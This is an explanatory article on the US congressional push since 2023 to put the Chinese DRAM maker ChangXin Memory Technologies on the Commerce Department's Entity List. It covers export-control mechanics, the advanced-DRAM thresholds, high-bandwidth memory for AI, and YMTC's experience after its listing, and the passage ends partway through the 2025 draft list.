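# The congressional campaign to put ChangXin Memory Technologies on the US Entity List

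## CXMT and what an Entity List designation does

Since May 2023, members of the United States Congress have pressed the Commerce Department to put ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of computer memory, on the Entity List. American goods, software and technology may go to foreign parties on this list only with a government licence. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has led the campaign under both the Biden and second Trump administrations. Its members have argued that CXMT supplies the Chinese military, that its memory will support Chinese AI computing, and that subsidies let it sell below cost and ruin its competitors. As of mid-November 2026, the department had not published a listing. The effect of a listing would depend on what the list legally restricts and how far other rules already restrict supplies to CXMT.

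Zhu Yiming founded CXMT in 2016 in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, and still chairs it. The company makes dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory that holds the data a computer, phone or server is using and loses it when the power goes off. It sells DDR4 and DDR5 chips for computers and servers, and low-power versions for phones. In *China’s CXMT Takes Aim at Global Leaders With High-End DDR5 Memory Chips* (2025), the Chinese business magazine Caixin ranked the chips that CXMT unveiled that November alongside those of Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean market leaders.

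Investors linked to the Hefei government own 36.8 percent of CXMT, and a national chip investment fund holds a smaller stake, but the company named no controlling shareholder in its 2026 prospectus. CXMT had 4 percent of the world DRAM market in the second quarter of 2025, when Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron together held more than 90 percent. By September 2026 its share was about 10 percent, which made it the fourth-largest producer.

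High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies (bare pieces of silicon) joined by vertical connections that run through the silicon. The stack sits beside an AI processor, which can read data from it much faster than from ordinary memory chips. Because making HBM requires good DRAM, American rules aimed at AI hardware also affect factories that produce memory for phones and laptops.

### From a vote to a licence requirement

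The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, publishes the Entity List. The interagency End-User Review Committee decides who goes on it. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee consists of representatives of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs it. Any member agency may propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. An agency that disagrees with the decision can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and finally to the President.

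The legal standard is fairly low. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including supplying parts for conventional weapons and obstructing American inspectors who want to check where goods have ended up. The lawmakers' military argument fits these examples most closely. Selling memory too cheaply is not on the list, so a listing on that ground would also need an argument that the commercial damage creates a risk to national security.

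The committee's final decision counts as clearance from every member agency to publish. The chair passes it to BIS, which drafts the amendment to the list. The procedure sets a deadline for the vote but not for publication, so a company can remain off the list after the committee votes to add it, as reportedly happened to CXMT in 2025. BIS can also write to individual exporters to require a licence for a particular customer, without publishing anything.

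An exporter needs a licence whenever a listed company is the buyer, consignee or end user of goods covered by the company's entry. According to BIS's general rules for the list, each entry has its own licence requirement and its own policy for reviewing applications. Almost none of the usual licence exceptions are available. People who speak of a listing as an embargo usually have in mind an entry that covers every item under American jurisdiction and carries a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials start from a refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. The committee could choose milder terms for CXMT.

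A listing also covers only the companies that BIS names. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule that automatically applies listings to firms at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule that November, after negotiations with China, and has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. While the rule is suspended, a CXMT listing would have to name each subsidiary it was meant to cover.

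### Foreign-made goods and footnote 4

An Entity List designation applies to items under American export jurisdiction. According to BIS's *Part 734*, these include everything located in the United States, everything of American origin anywhere in the world, and foreign-made goods in which controlled American components make up more than 25 percent of the value (the threshold for China and most other destinations). A machine that a Korean company builds with a few American parts would normally not be covered.

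The Foreign Direct Product Rule, which is really a family of rules, brings some of these goods back in. The version that matters most here applies to companies whose entries carry a marking known as footnote 4. A foreign-made item then needs an American licence if it meets two conditions:

- The item is the direct product of specified American technology or software for electronics, computing or telecommunications, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product.
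- The seller knows that the marked company is a party to the sale, or that the item will go into something that company makes, buys or orders.

Because chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American equipment, footnote 4 can apply to a chip that has never entered the United States. Not every listing carries the footnote. Listing CXMT without it would restrict the company's American suppliers but leave much of its foreign supply unrestricted, so a call to "list CXMT" can mean either of two rather different measures.

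### What already needs a licence

US export controls already limit what CXMT can buy. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* restrict supplies to any Chinese factory that makes "advanced-node" chips, whether or not its owner is on the Entity List. An exporter needs a licence for any item, however ordinary, that it knows will be used to produce chips at such a factory. If the exporter does not know how advanced the factory is, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. For companies with headquarters in China, officials generally review applications with a presumption of denial.

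The definition of advanced DRAM is therefore decisive, and BIS has changed it. In October 2022 it set the threshold at a production process of 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, a measure of how closely a chip's features sit together. That threshold was easy to avoid because it depended on how a manufacturer labelled its process. CXMT described its own as 18.5 nanometres, just above the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules*, though it had earlier called the same process 17 nanometres.

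In December 2024 BIS replaced its earlier definition of an advanced DRAM chip with physical measurements, and it tightened them six weeks later. *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a BIS presentation by Monroy, Chamberlain and colleagues, sets out the successive versions. Under the December rule, a DRAM chip was advanced if its memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. In January 2025 BIS changed the limits to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits, and added a third test, more than 3,000 vertical connections per die, to identify dies meant for stacking into HBM. A chip that meets any one of the tests counts as advanced.

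CXMT's DDR5 chip counts as advanced under the January definition, but not under the December one, on both cell size and density. SemiWiki published measurements showing that the chip packs 16 gigabits into 66.99 square millimetres, or 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre, with a cell of 0.0020 square micrometres. That cell is 20 percent smaller than the previous generation's, which puts the older cell at about 0.0025 square micrometres, just small enough to count as advanced under the January definition too.

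The market research firm TrendForce reached the same conclusion in *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025). It judged that the January rule covered every process CXMT was using, and reported that American equipment suppliers had begun pulling their staff out of CXMT's factories by mid-February, even though the company had not been listed.

BIS's direct product rule for foreign-made chipmaking equipment covers shipments to Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM, even if their owners are not on the Entity List. However, it largely exempts shipments from allied countries that have their own controls. According to a table by Monroy and colleagues, a foreign-made tool shipped from Japan or the Netherlands needs no American licence under this rule, but the same kind of tool needs one if an American-owned plant in Singapore ships it.

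So what would a listing add? For American tools and parts going into CXMT's production lines, rather little on paper. It would add more at the edges:

- The present rule leaves out assembly, testing and packaging that do not alter a chip's technology level. It also does not cover office equipment. An entry for all items would cover both.
- Officials now review an application case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product could do the same job. A stricter policy in the entry could close that opening.
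- The licence requirement would follow the company's name, and exporters would no longer have to establish what a given factory makes.
- Footnote 4 would reach many foreign-made goods besides chipmaking tools, and it has no exemption for Japan or the Netherlands.

The last of these is probably the largest, and it depends on footnote 4. Even then, the footnote would not cover every Dutch and Japanese machine. The existing equipment rule covers a tool just because it contains a chip made with American technology, but footnote 4 has no such clause. The machine itself would have to be a direct product of American technology or come from a plant that relies on it.

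### A spare part and a phone

Suppose an American toolmaker wants to send CXMT a replacement valve. If the valve is for an etching machine in a factory that makes advanced DRAM, the toolmaker already needs a licence and will probably not get one. If it is for a packaging line outside the present rule, the toolmaker may be able to ship it today. After a listing that covers all items with a presumption of denial, the toolmaker would need a licence in both cases and should expect a refusal.

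The Entity List restricts what can be sent to a listed company but does not forbid Americans to buy from it, so keeping CXMT's chips out of American products would require another law. An American phone maker, for example, could still buy CXMT memory after a listing, though giving CXMT test equipment or unpublished technical data could require a licence. Over time, a listing might leave CXMT with fewer chips to sell if its machines wear out and it cannot replace them, but that effect would be indirect and slow.

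### The Pentagon's list and the federal purchasing ban

Two other measures already name CXMT. One is the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the Section 1260H list after the provision that requires it. CXMT has been on it since January 2025, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). The criteria include ties to the Chinese state or armed forces and contributions to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the military.

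The Pentagon's list directly restricts the department's own purchases. From June 30, 2026, the department may not contract with listed companies, and from June 30, 2027, it may not buy their goods through other suppliers, with some exceptions (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026). The list does not stop an American company from selling to CXMT or buying from it. It can have indirect effects, however, because other parts of the government consult it. For instance, the President must report to Congress on whether listed companies belong on a separate Treasury list that bars Americans from trading their shares.

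The other measure is Section 5949 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2023, in which Congress itself named CXMT and two other Chinese chipmakers, SMIC and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) says that the section takes effect on December 23, 2027, and applies to executive agencies generally. The council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed the implementing regulation in February 2026.

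Section 5949 is the measure that would affect the phone maker. With limited exceptions, it bars agencies from buying products that contain the three companies' chips. The law firm Wiley warned in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* that suppliers may have to redesign products to comply. A company that sells phones to the federal government would have to use other memory in those phones, but it could keep using CXMT's chips in the phones it sells to everyone else.

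### What Congress can and cannot do

Under the present rules, the executive branch decides who is on the Entity List and when BIS publishes the entry. Lawmakers can write to the Commerce Secretary, hold hearings and publish evidence, but no member of Congress sits on the End-User Review Committee.

Congress can go around the list by passing a statute, as it did with Section 5949. The MATCH Act, a more ambitious bipartisan bill from April 2026 on chipmaking equipment, would place "Entity-List-like restrictions" on every CXMT factory, according to Rep. Baumgartner's office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. These restrictions would also last longer than a listing, because the committee can vote to remove a company from the list, whereas no later administration could undo the bill's controls on its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Will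 the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, but it had not become law by July 22, when TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026) reported on its status.

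## 2023 to January 2025: the Micron ban, the military argument and the Biden administration

On May 21, 2023, China's internet regulator announced that Micron's chips had failed a security review and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator did not specify the risk, but it called its checks "necessary measures" to safeguard national security, Fortune (2023) reported. Micron is the last American maker of computer memory, and mainland China accounted for more than 10 percent of its sales, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why China launched a cybersecurity review into US memory chip maker Micron*. But foreign manufacturers bought much of what Micron sold in China, and SpaceWar reported that it was unclear whether the decision applied to them.

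Two days later, Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the Select Committee, called on the Commerce Department to add CXMT to the Entity List "immediately" and to keep all American technology, however basic, from Chinese memory makers (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Gallagher Statement on Micron Ban*, 2023). He argued that Beijing was trying to scare Washington out of imposing export controls and to punish the companies that obeyed them, so the United States had to respond quickly. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also saw the ban as economic coercion. Export Compliance Daily (2023) quoted him as saying that the ban had nothing to do with the security of Micron's products.

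CXMT was an obvious target because it makes the same kind of chip as Micron and could hope to win Micron's Chinese customers. In the short run, though, other companies were likelier to gain. According to a report carried by Today in the Markets, Mark Li, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, expected Samsung and SK Hynix to take most of Micron's orders because memory chips are standardised and buyers can easily switch suppliers. CXMT had about 1 percent of the world DRAM market in 2023, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Gallagher seems to have recognised that other companies could benefit, since he also wanted Commerce and South Korea to stop foreign memory makers from filling the gap. A listing would have made it harder for CXMT to expand and take Micron's place over several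 years, but it would not have won back any of Micron's sales.

The idea of listing CXMT predated the ban. In 2022 senators of both parties had concentrated on YMTC, and Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. senators Schumer, Warner join calls to blacklist Chinese chipmaker YMTC* describes a letter that seven of them signed that summer. Then on May 3, 2023, with the Chinese review of Micron still under way, the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to the Director of National Intelligence about CXMT. Schumer (2023) argued that nobody should be allowed to replace Micron's lost production in China, and that this meant restricting CXMT's access to chipmaking tools, "the opposite of what is happening now". He asked for an urgent intelligence assessment of, among other things, the effect of licences that BIS had reportedly approved and the use of CXMT's chips by companies already on the blacklist.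 The second request was important because the case for a listing would depend largely on who used the chips and for what.

### The letter of June 1, 2023

McCaul and Gallagher made the case formally in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published. Most of the letter concerned Micron. They wanted Raimondo to persuade Japan and South Korea to keep their companies from taking the sales Micron lost, and they asked whether the Anti-Boycott Act of 2018 could be used against firms that helped enforce the Chinese ban. They devoted one substantial paragraph to CXMT, claiming that its products were "widely understood to serve military and surveillance end uses" and that it invested alongside the Chinese government and "military-tied entities". They argued that this gave BIS "a strong legal basis" for a listing, and asked for one with footnote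 4, which extends the licence requirement to many foreign-made goods.

The only evidence they cited for the claims about CXMT was a December 2022 report by the consultancy Horizon Advisory. Despite their confidence about the legal basis, they asked Raimondo at the end of the letter whether the information in that report was sufficient for a listing and, if not, "what specific facts would need to be furnished". They wanted a written answer and a staff briefing by June 15.

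CXMT denied taking part in national security work or having a relationship with the Chinese military. It described its backers as "reputable" private equity firms, financial institutions and technology companies, but named none of them. Leonard (2023), in *‘The time has come’*, also reported that the Commerce Department said it had received the letter and would reply through appropriate channels. There is no known public answer to the question about the evidence.

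### What "Project 506" documents

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, the founders of Horizon Advisory, which sells intelligence on supply chains, summarised their findings on CXMT in The Hill's *Indecent exposure in critical supply chains* (2022). By their account, Hefei began the closely guarded "506 Project" in 2016 to create a Chinese champion in DRAM. It drew on some 54 billion yuan of local government money, the backing of the national chip fund and managers from SMIC, the state-owned chipmaker. The project became CXMT in 2018 and started mass production in 2019.

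This is good evidence of state ties, which CXMT's later prospectus confirms. To support the military claim, the founders cited CXMT's co-investors and its customers and partners, including the drone maker DJI, the camera maker Hikvision, China Telecom and Huawei. They concluded that CXMT was "closely integrated into China's military and surveillance systems".

The customers support the surveillance part of that conclusion better than the military part. A company that sells memory to Hikvision is very probably selling memory for surveillance cameras. But DRAM is a general-purpose part and all four companies have large civilian businesses, so their presence on a customer list does not show that the Chinese armed forces bought CXMT's chips or that any went into a weapon. Co-investment with military-tied firms is weaker evidence still, since it concerns who else put money into a venture and not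 what CXMT made for anyone. Horizon Advisory's *Chip Risk Monitor*, a later product that covers CXMT and five other Chinese companies, scores closeness to industrial policy separately from ties to the military and surveillance sectors.

It is not publicly known who paid for the report, if anyone did. Micron had an interest in the outcome, and Ford (2024), in *Dell, Micron Backed a Group Raising Alarms on Rivals' China Ties*, found that it had helped to fund China Tech Threat, a group that pushed for restrictions on CXMT without disclosing its backers. A public affairs firm that had worked for Micron ran the group. Roslyn Layton, the group's co-founder, defended the secrecy by saying that Beijing targets people and companies that disagree with it. Ford does not connect Horizon Advisory with Micron, so Micron's funding of China Tech Threat is a reason for caution about the wider campaign but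 not for dismissing this report.

### Retaliation as a reason for listing

A company qualifies for the Entity List through its own activities, or the risk of them, so a wish to respond to the Chinese government's ban on Micron's chips was not enough on its own to list CXMT. Gallagher made no allegation about CXMT's conduct in his May statement. By June, he and McCaul were arguing that the ban should "invigorate" controls on companies that might threaten American security. They separately alleged that CXMT was such a company because of its military and surveillance customers.

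The ban therefore explains the timing of the demand, while the legal case relied on the Horizon report. That case had some chance of success, because the End-User Review Committee does not need proof that a chip ended up in a missile. Properly documented sales to Hikvision or Huawei might have been enough if the committee judged that they posed a significant risk. But the lawmakers' phrase "widely understood" does not provide the specific facts that the committee needs.

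### BIS considers a listing

By early 2024 BIS was considering action against CXMT for reasons that had little to do with Micron. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Blacklisting CXMT to Further Curb China’s Chip Advance* (2024) reported on March 8 that the bureau was weighing sanctions on CXMT and five other Chinese companies, though its sources stressed that the list was not final. McCaul, without naming CXMT, said the Commerce Department was preparing a package in response to Huawei. Huawei had launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor the previous August, while Raimondo was visiting China.

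CXMT replied that it complied with American export rules and that its chips went into "everyday consumer products". Speculation that CXMT had spent a year developing the capacity to make HBM was another reason for the new interest, according to Evertiq's *US could add CXMT to its list of sanctioned Chinese firms*. At that time CXMT was still buying less sophisticated equipment from the American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research, as the rules allowed.

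A listing looked probable, and Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, called further additions to the Entity List "highly likely" in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. But nothing followed for almost nine months. During that time, according to CSIS, CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM production in February 2024, soon after American commentators had named HBM as a logical next target for controls. A later listing could restrict spare parts and new machines, but it could not take back tools already in Hefei.

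Lawmakers also kept pressing for action against other Chinese companies. In October, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who had succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the Select Committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Raimondo about Huawei. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Ending Flow of Chipmaking Equipment* (2024) reports that they urged her to restrict sales of American chipmaking equipment to a "clandestine network" of companies working for Huawei.

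### The package of December 2, 2024

Seven weeks before the end of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) finally announced controls on HBM, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also announced 140 additions to the Entity List, most of them Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries. Some entries carried a new marking, footnote 5, which meant that a foreign-made tool could need an American licence if it contained even one chip made with American technology.

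CXMT was not among the 140. A few days earlier, *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) had called its absence from the draft a "notable omission", since officials had previously considered listing six of Huawei's suppliers. After the list was published, *U.S. tightens curbs on China’s access to AI memory, chip tools* (Hawkins, 2024) confirmed that the administration had considered CXMT and chosen not to add it.

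BIS had just stopped foreign companies from selling advanced HBM to China, but it had not listed CXMT, which CSIS judged to be one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to making it. CSIS saw little strategic sense in banning exports of a product while allowing China to buy the machines that make it. The package did restrict sales to all of China of some equipment for making the vertical connections in HBM, and the older restrictions on advanced factories remained. But the definition of advanced DRAM that BIS adopted that day did not cover CXMT's main chips.

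### Allies, toolmakers and the omission

Officials and analysts told the Washington Post that the administration had dropped several factories, including CXMT's, after pressure from allies and American industry (Stars and Stripes, 2024). It is less clear who applied the pressure and how much it mattered.

The American toolmakers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA had argued for months against unilateral restrictions on important Chinese customers, including the six Huawei suppliers. They said Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands would take the business. CXMT was a very large customer. Its capacity had grown from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to figures CSIS cited, and it was aiming for 300,000. CSIS concluded that the equipment industry had found these purchases "too attractive to turn down". The toolmakers therefore had a strong motive to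 oppose restrictions, but this does not show how officials made their decision.

The Post's sources disagreed about the lobbying. Two American officials said that the Commerce Department had been receptive when toolmakers sought looser controls on Huawei's factories, but that the White House and the Departments of State, Energy and Defense had resisted and the proposal had failed. A third official said that lobbying "was not part of the interagency calculus". The failed proposal was the only episode these officials described in detail, and it did not concern CXMT.

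Reports about Japan are more specific but have weaker sourcing. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, cited sources in China's supply chain as saying that Japan had played a crucial role in keeping CXMT off the list. CSIS repeated the claim but called it unconfirmed, and the Japanese government declined to comment to the Post. Japan's commercial interest is clear. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* noted that Tokyo Electron was a major supplier to CXMT and had earned 45 percent of its recent revenue in China.

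The administration did not officially explain why it left out CXMT. Asked about companies linked to Huawei that were missing from the list, a senior official said the additions were aimed at Chinese firms trying to develop advanced chips, whatever their associations. That hardly explains the omission, because CXMT was trying to develop HBM. The answer also fits poorly with the rule, which cited the risk of helping Huawei as a ground for several listings.

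Raimondo's better argument was about foreign supply. On December 7 she told a defence forum that she had to make sure China could not "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans". The new rules on foreign-made tools largely exempted Japan and the Netherlands, so if CXMT had been listed on those terms and Japan had kept approving sales to it, American companies would have lost business, much of it to Tokyo Electron. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who criticised the package sharply, agreed in ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* that controls have to be multilateral or other countries will fill the gap. He complained that the administration had greatly extended its reach over foreign goods and then spared the factories where this would have mattered.

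The research firm Rhodium Group argued in *Slaying Self-Reliance* that press reports had wrongly described the rules as lightweight, and that the rules combined powerful controls on foreign-made goods with listings centred on Huawei and SMIC. The administration also did more about CXMT than the December list suggests. In January it tightened its definition of advanced DRAM, which brought the company under the factory rules without a listing.

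### Moolenaar's letter to Raimondo

Moolenaar wrote to Raimondo on December 4, before that correction. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) published, he welcomed the HBM controls and the listing of some of Huawei's factories, then described what he called loopholes. He wrote that BIS had taken no action against CXMT, although the company was "poised to become a leader" in the HBM technology that BIS had just controlled. He cited an August news report that CXMT had started mass production of HBM2, an older generation. He did not repeat his predecessor's 2023 claims about military customers.

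CXMT took up one sentence. Moolenaar gave more space to other parts of the package:

- BIS had created a licence exception for particular factories, and its terms for SMIC differed between Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Moolenaar thought this would be even easier to evade than a list of companies.
- Two chipmakers in Huawei's network, SwaySure and Shenzhen Pengxinxu, could still get some American technology.
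- Suppliers could still ship to some listed factories joined to unlisted ones by a bridge or tunnel. He cited a report that SMIC had linked two of its plants in this way, and warned that it could move restricted technology between them.

Moolenaar saw "no national security justification" for any of this and wrote that it seemed to confirm press reports of industry influence over BIS, citing the Washington Post article. The article supports the claim that toolmakers lobbied hard and that some in Commerce were sympathetic, but it does not establish that lobbying kept CXMT off the list, and it includes an official's denial. Moolenaar also did not address the argument about foreign supply, which is at least partly about national security because a control that merely changes the supplier does not slow CXMT down.

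He asked Raimondo to use her remaining weeks in office to close the loopholes. He also asked the department to preserve all documents and communications about the package so that Donald Trump's transition team could look for other loopholes.

### The Pentagon's designation

On January 7, 2025, the Pentagon added CXMT to its Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", a designation CXMT later challenged in court. The battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent joined the list at the same time, and both called their inclusion a mistake, TrendForce reported. Han and Shen reported in *US blacklists Chinese DRAM maker CXMT as warning rather than substantive measure* that industry observers saw CXMT's addition as more a warning than a substantive sanction.

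The Pentagon's stated grounds for listing CXMT are narrower than what McCaul and Gallagher alleged in 2023, although the list's name suggests that it had confirmed their allegation. In the 2026 version, which USC (the University of Southern California) reproduces, the Pentagon cites CXMT's affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and with the body that supervises China's central state-owned companies. The entry contains no finding that the armed forces use CXMT's chips. The Pentagon does cite a direct affiliation with the People's Liberation Army for Hikvision, one of the customers in Horizon's account.

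## 2025 to June 2026: the AI memory argument and the listing that was not published

On May 12, 2025, four senators asked Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's Commerce Secretary, to put CXMT on the Entity List: Republicans James Risch and Mike Crapo of Idaho, and Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. In a letter published by Senator Schumer's office (2025), they argued that CXMT would soon make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would strengthen Chinese AI and, through it, the Chinese armed forces. They did not repeat the 2023 claims about CXMT's military and surveillance customers.

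The senators wrote that CXMT was, by some estimates, three years behind the world leaders in HBM. It planned to have HBM3 in production by early 2026 and the next version, HBM3E, shortly afterwards. The senators praised the HBM controls of December 2024 but called CXMT's absence from the Entity List "increasingly untenable". They also wanted the Foreign Direct Product Rule applied so that CXMT could not use foreign technology instead, but did not specify whether they meant the footnote 4 or footnote 5 version.

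Three of the four signers represented states where Micron, a commercial rival of CXMT, had its headquarters (Idaho) or was planning a very large factory complex (New York). The fourth, Warren, has no Micron factory in her state. The senators did not mention Micron in the letter, and its presence in their states does not establish why they signed.

### Why memory limits AI computing

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory. It does very little arithmetic with each weight, so when serving one user, the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

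Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and the processor must read all of them for each token. Memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second can supply them all 40 times a second, so the user gets at most 40 tokens a second. If the memory delivers 0.4 terabytes a second, the limit is 4 tokens a second, and the answer appears more slowly than most people read. A faster processor would not raise either limit.

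HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack as 1.2 terabytes a second and its capacity as 24 to 36 gigabytes. Four 36-gigabyte stacks would hold this model and deliver somewhat more than the 4 terabytes a second in the example.

Engineers can partly get around the limit:

- A server can read the weights once and use them for many users at the same time. With the slower memory, 30 users could in principle get 4 tokens a second each, or 120 in total, but each of them would still wait just as long.
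- A company can split the model across ten processors with slow memory. Each one then reads only 10 gigabytes per token, and the user is back to 40 tokens a second in the ideal case, at the cost of ten processors and the links between them.
- Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token.

Training is also less sensitive to memory bandwidth, because the processor works on many tokens at once and so does more computation each time it reads the weights. Poor memory therefore makes AI computing slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

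Chinese chip companies have behaved as if memory were a constraint. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly seeking HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more. Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made it harder to expand production.

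This supports the first half of the senators' argument. For the second half, about the military benefit, they offered only a general statement that China wants "dual-use applications that support military modernization". Their case was still easier to make than the one in 2023, because they did not have to trace CXMT's chips to a particular military customer. The committee had to accept that more AI computing in China was itself a security risk, and BIS had already acted on that view when it restricted HBM sales.

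### CXMT's progress in HBM

CXMT began risk production of HBM3E in August 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Risk production is an early run before a process is fully proven. The Information first reported the small-scale production in *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. By late October, CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months, Reuters reported. Mass production could start in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

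Reuters' sources said only about 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT has to make about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. One source expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products and said it had performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. CXMT did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

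The senators were right that CXMT was moving towards HBM3E, but the schedule they cited was optimistic. It is unclear whether CXMT met the early-2026 date for HBM3, and its HBM3E was still at the sample stage that autumn. The estimate of a three-year gap has been more accurate so far. SK Hynix began volume production of HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT will be about three years behind if it does the same in 2027. The leading manufacturers have also moved to the next generation, HBM4, and Samsung said in July 2026 that it had expanded its HBM4 sales.

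CXMT had therefore not clearly closed the gap, as the senators feared it would. But even small quantities of expensive, second-rate HBM are useful to Chinese chip designers who cannot legally buy anything better.

HardverFokusz.hu also reports 3,000 vertical connections for each layer of CXMT's stack. The American definition of an advanced DRAM chip includes any die with more than 3,000. If the figure is exact rather than rounded, CXMT may have designed its chip to stay at the limit, much as it once labelled its process 18.5 nanometres when the threshold was 18. Doing so would probably have gained it little, since its recent DRAM already counts as advanced on other grounds.

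### What happened to YMTC

The senators wrote that listing had "proven effective" with companies such as Huawei. YMTC is a closer comparison for CXMT because it is also a state-backed memory maker. It produces NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. BIS added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, when it had an estimated 5 to 6 percent of the world NAND market, according to Wang in *US adds 36 Chinese companies to export blacklist*.

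The following year, YMTC reportedly laid off a tenth of its staff, cancelled equipment orders and delayed its expansion. State-backed investors put in $7 billion, but by October 2023 the company had spent it, partly on replacing American equipment, and was raising billions more.

YMTC nevertheless kept improving its products. That same month the analysis firm TechInsights reported that YMTC was shipping a 232-layer flash chip with a record density, and in early 2025 the company started shipping a new generation with a density comparable to SK Hynix's. Counterpoint Research estimated that YMTC supplied 14 percent of the world's NAND, measured in bits, in the second quarter of 2026. That made it third in the world by volume, but only fifth by revenue because it sells mostly to consumers. YMTC has clearly grown a great deal since 2022, although the estimate of its share that year may have used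 a different measure.

A listing can evidently hurt a Chinese memory maker for a year or so without stopping it. YMTC's long-run loss is harder to estimate, because the company might have grown even faster without the listing. Not all of the early damage came from the Entity List, since the October 2022 factory controls had taken effect just two months before the listing and the memory market was weak.

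CXMT may find foreign equipment harder to replace than YMTC does. Flash makers such as YMTC can increase density by stacking more layers, and YMTC has reportedly found ways to do this with less advanced tools. DRAM makers such as CXMT rely more on shrinking each cell, which requires precise lithography machines that Chinese suppliers cannot yet match. But CXMT has much more money. It earned about $18.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while YMTC needed rescuing in 2023.

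Critics argue that listing Chinese chipmakers speeds up China's replacement of foreign tools, and YMTC provides some evidence for this. By July 2026 it had reportedly replaced around half of its equipment with Chinese machines, and it planned to buy more than half of the tools for its next plant from Chinese suppliers. These orders give Chinese toolmakers revenue and a demanding customer to learn from. If a listing forced CXMT to make the same switch, American toolmakers could lose its business permanently, and Washington would have less to withhold.

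There are good replies to this argument. More than three years after its listing, YMTC still has foreign machines in half of its production lines, so it still depends on foreign parts and servicing. China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before BIS listed YMTC. The factory rules had already given CXMT a strong reason to buy Chinese tools, and a listing would have strengthened it only slightly. A version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule that reached CXMT's Japanese and Dutch suppliers might have delayed its HBM programme, but YMTC's record suggests that it would not have ended it.

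### The draft list and the trade truce

BIS was already working on a listing when the senators wrote. On May 15 the Financial Times reported, citing five people, that the Commerce Department was considering adding CXMT and other Chinese companies to the Entity List. According to Ward (2025), in *US eyes placing more Chinese companies on ‘entity list,’ FT reports*, BIS had drafted a list that also included subsidiaries of SMIC and YMTC, but a recent trade deal had complicated the timing.

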